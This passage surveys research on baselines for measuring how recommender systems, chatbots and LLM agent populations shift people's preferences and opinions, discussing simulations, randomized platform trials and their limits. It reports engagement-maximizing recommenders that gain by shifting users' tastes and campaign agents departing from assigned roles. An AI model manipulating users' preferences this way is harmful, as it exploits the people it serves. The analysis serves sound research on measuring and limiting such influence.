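People may stop using a recommender that chooses items at random. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated a political news platform whose users become dissatisfied when they see too little they want to click, and may then leave permanently. With random recommendations, most of the 1,000 users had left by about step 60, and all had left by step 80. Their political beliefs had barely changed, partly because a feed in this simulation has little influence on users until they have clicked on a fair amount of it. A simple recommender that identified each user's favorite category kept nearly everyone until step 500, but by then their beliefs had clustered in seven narrow bands.

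A designer trying to compare the two feeds at step 500 would have no random-feed users left. The baseline would need an assumption about how people's beliefs develop after they leave the platform, and that assumption would cover more than four fifths of the period.

The platform's present recommender could serve as the default instead, but it may keep learning while the designers measure it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, points out that even a temporary change to what people see gives an adaptive recommender new data about them.

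### Learning how tastes change

Farquhar and colleagues knew the rules of their site, so they could simulate the default policy exactly. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues asked what designers could do with only the data a platform has, namely the items it showed people and the ones they chose.

Each simulated user's tastes are represented by a direction on a circle, and so is each item. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Users tend to choose items close to their tastes, and they choose most consistently when their tastes are near 80° or, especially, 270°. A recommender can therefore get more engagement from users with tastes near those angles.

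After each step, the user predicts what future feeds will contain and moves towards tastes that would let her enjoy them, with her present tastes given 90% of the weight. All the users' tastes start near 130°. With a random feed, they tend to drift towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximize engagement over the whole period drives them to 270°.

The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and trained a model on 7,500 of them. The model estimates a user's current tastes from her history. An assumed *choice model*, which gives the probability of each choice for given tastes, then turns this estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training fits the predicted choices to the recorded ones, so it requires no data on users' true tastes. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had it pick a feed, drew a choice from the model's prediction, added both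 to the history and repeated the process.

Penalizing a recommender during training requires the harder task of estimating what a particular user's tastes would be by now if her feed had been random. The method first infers her starting tastes from her history, then predicts how they would have changed with random feeds. It doesn't carry over later chance events in her life, such as a sister taking up astronomy, and it recovers only her starting tastes, not the expectations that help shape them. Carroll and colleagues found that these estimates were generally less accurate than their forecasts of a user's next choice.

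Estimates of users' tastes depend heavily on the assumed choice model, because without one, the same clicks could come from strong tastes and careless choices or from weak tastes and careful ones. Carroll and colleagues deliberately used a somewhat wrong choice model in one test and still got good estimates, but larger errors in the model made the results worse. They suggest comparing choice models by how well each predicts recorded choices, which can expose a bad one. However, they acknowledge that different tastes can sometimes lead to exactly the same choices, in which case checking against clicks would not help.

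The training data also made the random feed easier to predict than it would be in practice. In half of the histories, the recommender showed the random feed 80% of the time. About one in nine of those, or roughly 540 of the 10,000 histories, would be expected to contain only random feeds. The model was therefore trained on hundreds of histories just like the ones it had to predict, although Carroll and colleagues describe the random recommender as a policy for which they had no training data. Few users of a real platform have ever seen a random feed, let alone ten in a row.

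### What the penalty achieved

Carroll and colleagues used two start-anchored baselines together. One was the user's starting tastes, and the other was the tastes she would have developed with a random feed. For each step, they calculated how well the item she chose suited her actual tastes, her starting tastes and her random-feed tastes. Call the totals $E$, $E_0$ and $E_{\text{rnd}}$. Their distance from the starting tastes, for example, is $E-E_0$. With a weight of one third on each distance, the penalized objective is

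$$E-\tfrac13(E-E_0)-\tfrac13(E-E_{\text{rnd}})=\tfrac13\left(E+E_0+E_{\text{rnd}}\right)$$

They trained the penalized recommenders to maximize this quantity, apart from the constant factor. They first did this with full access to the true rules, to test the penalty separately from the learned model. In the table, "short-sighted" recommenders maximize over only the present step, and "long-horizon" ones maximize over the whole period.

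| Engagement measured by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual tastes ($E$) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes ($E_0$) | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed tastes ($E_{\text{rnd}}$) | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues regard the sum as a better measure of true value than any of its parts. But the penalized recommender was trained to maximize this sum, so its high score mostly confirms that the training worked and doesn't show whether the users were better off.

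The two recommenders without a penalty give more independent evidence about the metric, because neither was trained on the baseline terms. The longer-horizon recommender earned more engagement than the shorter-horizon one when measured by users' actual tastes (7.49 versus 5.71), but less when measured by either baseline. The metric therefore flagged the recommender that shifted users' tastes more. The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would gain by shifting tastes, and they say that not every real platform will have that property.

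The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, although the paper describes the loss as slight. The penalized long-horizon recommender even got less engagement than the short-sighted one without a penalty. Many platforms would hesitate to accept that loss, though one could reply that part of the 7.49 came from changing people and was never a legitimate gain.

Unlike a true distance, the distance measure can be negative. In the last column, the distance from the starting tastes is −0.93, because the items that users chose suited those tastes better than their actual ones, by 6.21 to 5.28. A negative value acts as a bonus for a feed that fits a user's starting tastes better than her actual ones. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static, and they hoped that combining several measures would prevent this. They trained with both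 baselines at once, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

When the researchers no longer allowed themselves the true rules, they trained new long-horizon recommenders entirely on the learned model. They then scored all four long-horizon recommenders twice, once with the true rules and once with the model's estimates:

| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Estimated sum |
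|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained with the true rules | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained with the true rules | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the learned model reduced the penalized recommender's true sum only slightly, from 16.05 to 15.52. This is probably the most encouraging result in the paper, because a platform could train this way without experimenting on its users.

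The estimates are less reliable as a measure of harm. For the two recommenders without a penalty, true engagement measured by random-feed tastes was −1.09 and −1.83, but the model estimated 2.05 and 1.48, which made the most manipulative recommenders look better than they were. For the recommenders trained with the true rules, the model also underestimated the engagement lost to the penalty, at about 3% instead of 30%.

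The estimates correctly rank penalized recommenders against unpenalized ones but reverse the order of the two penalized recommenders, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the ranking is correct. A designer could therefore use such a model to catch a very bad recommender, but not to choose between two similar ones or to set a limit on acceptable influence.

The researchers list several limitations. They expect real preferences to depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what people expect to see, and think that learning this might take far more data, and more varied data. They also doubt that a quantity inferred from momentary choices captures what people want in the long run, or even that fixed preferences exist. One could add to their list that every simulated user started with nearly the same tastes and had to choose something at every step, with no option to stop.

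### Later work with learned models

Some newer proposals avoid estimating tastes. *Recommendation World Models for Future-State Control* (2026) trains a model to predict measurable features of a user's future history, such as its mix of categories or how concentrated it is. The designer sets a target $z^*$ for the feature, and the system looks for recommendations that move the feature closer to $z^*$ without earning less than an existing recommender, the *anchor*. The designer can check these predictions against later records, which isn't possible with hidden tastes.

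The anchor is a kind of default policy, but it serves only as a minimum for the recommender's performance. The target determines where the user ought to end up, so this method deliberately gives the system a control incentive. That is reasonable if the designer knows what mix is good for people, but by definition designers don't know this for a fragile variable. They could set the target to the mix that the user would have had under the anchor, which would turn the method into a deviation penalty with a default-policy baseline.

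Kanwal and Tran suggest another way to do without hidden tastes, by comparing what people would choose in a fixed situation. For instance, designers could predict which articles a user would choose from the same page of 20 after a month with the new feed and after a month with the reference feed. Because the page is the same, any difference comes from the user, not from the articles on offer. In Carroll and colleagues' measure, the recommender still influences which items count, because the user picks them from its feed. A fixed page removes that influence, but the prediction for the reference feed remains as hard as before.

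### Users played by language models

Since at least 2023, researchers have also simulated users with large language models instead of writing them by hand. *Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) describes asking a model how relevant an item is to a given user and converting the answer into a click probability. This works even for feeds that the platform has never shown anyone and so has no records of. The method could supply the choice model that Carroll and colleagues had to assume. A baseline also requires a prediction of how months of such feeds would change the user, which a single relevance score doesn't provide.

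*AlignUSER* (2026) comes closer to a counterfactual. It trains language models to imitate users of a recommender, and for each situation it generates three actions the user did not take and simulates what would have followed. The model thus learns how the site would have responded to other actions, but for a baseline, designers need to know how the user would have behaved on a different site.

Known biases in these simulated users would also distort a baseline. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that simulated users accept unrealistically many recommendations and favour popular items, and describes an attempt to correct these biases by automatically rewriting the users' instructions. Users who accept almost anything would stay with a random feed that real people would abandon, the reverse of what happened in Sparr's simulation.

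A simulated user's preference for popular items could hide a recommender's influence. Suppose a real user would choose political articles 60% of the time after a month with one feed and 20% after a month with another. If a simulated user ignores her own tastes half the time and picks whatever is popular, the difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. A deviation penalty based on that difference would be half as large as it should be.

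*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) identifies a problem that affects imputation more directly. Designers of simulated users usually specify a person's preferences separately from her activity level, and assume that her activity level affects only how long she browses. The paper finds that when a language model simulates the user, the activity setting also affects the preferences she displays, which distorts evaluations based on her satisfaction.

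On a recommender platform, a user's activity would normally be part of the robust state, and her tastes would be the fragile variable. Suppose designers simulate a user with a language model, impute her tastes from a baseline run, and let her activity respond to the new feed. If they update her activity by changing the activity setting in the model's instructions, they may also change her tastes. The recommender could then gain by making her more active to shift what she appears to like. The path-specific objective is supposed to remove this effect of the robust state on the fragile variable.

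## Measured drift in people and in language-model populations

Designers don't have to assume how a fragile variable changes without the agent if they can observe a *comparison group*, meaning similar people (or simulated people) who never deal with the agent. Let $m_0$ be the average value at the start, and let $m_{\text{agent}}$ and $m_{\text{comp}}$ be the two groups' averages at the end. Then

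$$\text{drift}=m_{\text{comp}}-m_0,\qquad \text{effect}=m_{\text{agent}}-m_{\text{comp}}$$

The change an observer sees in the agent's group is the sum of the agent's effect and the drift. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, they can estimate the effect from the final measurements alone, but they also need the starting average to find the drift. A trial can therefore measure an effect well without showing how far people would have drifted anyway.

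### Campaigns in a population of language models

*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) describes populations of 30 agents played by a language model. Each agent has a persona with an age band, occupation, location, news habit and writing style. It reads the opinions of four other agents and, in every round, rewrites its own short opinion on a claim. After the run, a separate model scores each opinion from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance).

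Two further agents run campaigns, a proponent arguing for the claim and a challenger arguing against it. Each can deliver 250 messages over 25 rounds, followed by eight rounds in which neither sends anything. Nasim and Fay tested eight claims with no campaign, with each campaign alone and with both together. They compared each campaign run with a no-campaign run that had the same network, personas and starting attitudes. The no-campaign run is a start-anchored inaction baseline that the experimenters can observe instead of forecasting.

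The two runs are matched only on their starting conditions. Nasim and Fay don't list the randomness in how a model words its replies among the things the runs share, so this isn't the shared randomness described earlier. That matters little for an average over 16 runs, but an agent's opinion in the no-campaign run doesn't show what the same agent in the campaign run would have written without the campaign.

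Without any campaign, average opinion moved by −0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, and by +0.15 on the claim that vaccination has substantially reduced childhood mortality. Starting attitudes had the same distribution for every claim, so the direction of the drift came from the claim itself. Populations drifted towards rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones, and moved slightly towards rejecting contested ones. Nasim and Fay chose the eight claims after short test runs to cover different kinds of drift, so the results show that drift can be substantial, but not how large it typically is.

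When both campaigns were running, drift made up about two fifths of the raw change on the MMR claim. This implies a raw change of about −0.37, of which about −0.22 remains after subtracting drift. An observer who used the starting value as the baseline would attribute the whole −0.37 to the campaigns.

Even the −0.22 did not come from a real contest, because the proponent argued that the claim was false in 97% of its messages, typically after announcing that it would not defend it. The challenger supported the childhood-mortality claim in 58% of its messages, and its campaign raised acceptance by 0.21. A comparison run therefore measures the effect of what a campaign agent did, which may not be what its designers told it to do. On the three contested claims, both sides argued their assigned positions in at least 76% of messages and moved the population in opposite directions.

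A baseline also has to specify what other actors are doing. On the claim that economic growth can be fully decoupled from carbon emissions, opinion ended 0.15 above the no-campaign run when the proponent spent its budget early and the challenger spent late, but only 0.06 above it when both spent early. Each average comes from eight runs and is fairly uncertain. Both compare two campaigns with none, so neither gives the proponent's own contribution. Measuring that would require subtracting the result of a run with only the challenger. Similarly, a recommender's users see advertisements, political campaigns and other recommenders, so a baseline without the recommender should keep these in.

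### Losing variety without moving on average

The populations' opinions also became more uniform without any campaign. Variance fell by 29% to 45% on every claim, and the size of the fall was unrelated to the drift in the average opinion.

Subtracting the average drift can't correct for this, because taking the same number $d$ from everybody's opinion leaves the spread unchanged:

$$\operatorname{Var}(z-d)=\operatorname{Var}(z)$$

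Suppose half of a population starts at −0.6 and the other half at +0.6, and that without any campaign they end at −0.46 and +0.46. The average stays at 0, so the measured drift is 0, but the variance falls by 41%, from 0.36 to about 0.21. A designer who corrected each person's opinion for average drift would subtract nothing, and would wrongly attribute each person's 0.14 shift to the system.

Nasim and Fay therefore also subtract the variance of the matched no-campaign run. With this correction, every type of campaign left less variety than no campaign, whichever way it moved the average. In networks of two communities with opposing views, nearly all the extra loss came from the communities moving closer together, while the variety within each changed little. Matching both the average and the variance would still not show who had moved where.

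These populations are not reliable stand-ins for people, for several reasons. All the agents run on the same underlying model. In a pilot where the agents chose their own opening opinions, every one of them hedged and scored exactly 0, so Nasim and Fay assigned the starting attitudes. Some of the later convergence may just be agents gradually giving up an assigned role and returning to the model's usual view. Nasim and Fay also cite a benchmark built from human group discussions, in which role-playing language models converged more than people did.

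Nasim and Fay's agents also read every message addressed to them and cannot withhold their opinions. Nobody has checked the opinion scores against human judgement. Nasim and Fay present their results as findings about artificial populations. Designers can copy the matched comparison, but they would have to measure drift in real people separately.

### Trials in which people leave a platform

In a deactivation trial, researchers randomly choose some of a platform's users to close their accounts for a few weeks while the others keep using it. The people who leave provide the inaction baseline, though researchers would normally call them the treatment group. The platform's effect is the difference in outcomes between the people who stay and the people who leave.

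Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Deactivating either account reduced political participation, mainly online, but had almost no effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Deactivating Facebook may have reduced net votes for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

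Results from other deactivation trials differ somewhat. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that a Facebook trial run by Allcott and others in 2018 did reduce political polarization. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little*, people who left Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed. Combining several such trials, the researchers estimate a gain of 0.05 standard deviations. If well-being were normally distributed, this would move a person from the median to about the 52nd percentile.

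The main results of these trials are differences between groups, so they don't show how much the users who stayed on Facebook changed during the trial. Many people's political views probably change in the last weeks of an election campaign, whether or not they use Facebook. A before-and-after comparison would mix those changes with the effect of leaving.

The baseline from a deactivation trial is also re-anchored, because it starts on the day people leave the platform. They keep any friends, habits and opinions they acquired over years of using it. They also fill the time with something else, possibly another platform with a similar recommender.

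### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological and algorithmic feeds on the social network X. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The algorithmic feed reorders posts and adds some from other accounts. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the trial.

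Of these users, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed before the trial and 1,206 the chronological one. The trial therefore measured the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. If the chronological feed is the default policy, the users who started and stayed on it provide the baseline.

One study measured drift directly. About 23% of people who stayed on the chronological feed said at the end that they were using X less than before, compared with about 18% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed. Without a comparison group, the algorithm might have appeared to cause 18% of its new users to cut down, when an even larger share would have done so without it.

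The researchers asked about policies and current events only at the end, so the drift in those opinions is unknown, but the final answers still show the effect of the feed. The table gives the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and the share who viewed Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky negatively.

| Feed before the trial | Feed during the trial | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
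|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on moved both answers noticeably, but switching it off hardly moved them. Switching it on shifted people by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. The estimate for switching it off was 0.02 in the same direction, and its p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal would have been −0.12, which the trial was large enough to detect. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

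### Whether people return to the baseline

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks with the algorithm, 11.7% of former chronological users followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers estimate that the newly followed accounts would have put 60% more posts by conservative accounts into the first group's chronological feeds. Long-standing users of the algorithm didn't unfollow conservative accounts when they switched it off.

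This affects the choice of where to start a default-policy baseline. Here the list of followed accounts is part of the robust state $s$, and the user's opinions are the fragile variable $z$. If the designers restart the baseline from today's $s_t$ and $z_t$, they run the chronological feed on a list that the algorithm helped to choose. The baseline opinions then stay close to the actual ones, so the algorithm appears to have little influence. A start-anchored baseline would use the list that the person would have built without the algorithm.

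Researchers could easily make the same mistake with a trial that only switches an algorithm off. A large trial of this kind on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues argue that such a result doesn't rule out that the algorithm had changed attitudes earlier and that the change persisted.

However, their evidence for persistence comes from two different groups of people, and nobody in the trial switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm and then back. Users of the chronological feed were somewhat older and more educated. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics barely changed the results, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups might still differ in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control. A better test would switch chronological users to the algorithm for seven weeks and then switch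 a random half of them back.

Gauthier and colleagues also suggest that this mechanism may explain why leaving a platform has political effects when changing the feed does not, since people who leave stop seeing the accounts they follow. The 2018 Facebook trial fits this explanation, but the 2020 deactivation trial fits it less well because polarization hardly changed.

The quiet rounds in Nasim and Fay's simulation allow a more direct test, though only on language models. Nasim and Fay report in their main text that the effect of a campaign didn't fade on any of the eight topics. In the appendix, however, they describe exceptions on two claims, about genetically modified food and 5G networks, where the proponent's small gains disappeared once the campaign ended.

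The researchers also replayed the same deliveries to agents whose opinions are numbers. In each round, these agents move 30% of the way back to their starting opinions, so only about $0.7^8\approx0.06$ of an effect should remain after eight quiet rounds. The largest remaining effect was 0.016. The language-model agents also had a nominal weight of 0.3 on their starting opinions, but the effect usually persisted in them. How quickly a population recovers therefore depends on how its members revise their opinions, which the designers can't infer from a parameter in the instructions.

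### Chatbots and word games

Some chatbot trials have no comparison group that goes without a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), every participant used one for four weeks. By the end they were slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less with other people. These changes are measured from the participants' starting values, which in effect serve as a fixed-state baseline. The researchers warn that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

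Participants also became more emotionally dependent on chatbots. The season is a less likely explanation for this, but a comparison group would still have helped show how much of the increase the study caused.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who used a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks with a control group that played word games. Both groups did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships.

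Chatbot users did report a stronger desire to connect with other people. Their average was 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, compared with 1.46 and 1.49 in the word-game group. The word-game group's average drifted by only 0.03 during that week. The researchers tested five outcomes, so it was more likely that one would differ by chance.

Playing word games is one possible way to define the do-nothing baseline. It controls for the effects of having a daily task and answering questionnaires, which a group given neither would not. But the games could also affect people, and phoning a friend for the same ten minutes would have been a very different baseline.

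### A neutral assistant as the default policy

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, came close to recording people's preferences under a default policy, although their purpose was to test memory systems for personal assistants. These systems have to distinguish a user's real change of mind from a passing remark or a false preference that an attacker has planted.

Hossain and colleagues had forty people use an assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. Everyone used the same fixed model, which kept no memory that would let it adapt to them. This ensured that none of the memory systems being compared could shape the conversations used to test them. After each session, participants labelled every preference that the software had extracted from their conversations as genuine, temporary, specific to a context or incorrect. The researchers then replayed the saved conversations,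 unchanged, to each memory system.

This is in effect imputation with a default-policy baseline. A memory system can't improve its score by making users more predictable, because their side of the conversation is already recorded. But the replay holds more fixed than the path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues does, because users never respond to the new system. If the system asks a clarifying question, the answer comes from the participant's stored label.

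"Neutral" here means that the assistant was the same for everyone and didn't personalize its answers. It could still have influenced participants' preferences. An assistant that always suggests a particular programming language may make all forty participants like that language more, and the recorded preferences would include this shift. A comparison group without an assistant could have revealed it, but the study had none. Participants also labelled only the preferences that the software found, so the labels don't fully measure how their preferences changed.

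A company could adapt this design by keeping a random group of users on a fixed assistant and regularly asking them the same questions as everyone else. This would measure average drift under the default policy for as long as the company maintained the group. Assigning people when they first sign up would make the baseline start-anchored for that product.

### What a comparison group cannot measure

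Even a perfect trial measures only the distribution of outcomes in each group, not what an individual's outcome would have been in the other group. In the X trial, 25.2% of new algorithm users and 19.6% of continuing chronological users considered the Trump investigations unacceptable. Taking these figures as exact, the share whom the algorithm brought to that view could be anywhere between 5.6% and 25.2%. It would be 5.6% if the algorithm led nobody to give up the view, and 25.2% if everyone who would have held the view under the chronological feed gave it up under the algorithm. A designer who wants to penalize a recommender for changing a particular user's view therefore can't tell from the trial whether it did.

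Effects can also spread between the groups. Suppose an algorithm directly raises its users' interest in politics by 6 points. Suppose it also rewards political posts, so people write more of them, and this raises everyone's interest by 4 points, even among people with a chronological feed. A trial that moves a few thousand people to the chronological feed would find an effect of 6 points, although the algorithm's total effect on its users is 10. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this limitation about the Facebook and Instagram feed trial, which couldn't capture how ranking algorithms change what people post.

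Randomizing whole communities instead of individuals can capture some of this spread, as long as people mostly read posts from their own community. Nasim and Fay could go further by removing the campaigns from an entire population. In one run, the agents write 1,020 opinions, while the two campaigns write at most 50 messages between them. Each message goes only to the agents a campaign has paid to reach, but their readers all see what they write next. A run without campaigns excludes that indirect influence too.

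No trial can create a world in which the system never existed. People who leave Facebook today still read newspapers that adapted to it and talk to friends who use it. Even if researchers give a new user a chronological feed, that user joins a platform where other people have spent years learning what the algorithm promotes. Before a system's release, researchers can still measure how people change without it, but they can't collect those measurements once it is in general use.
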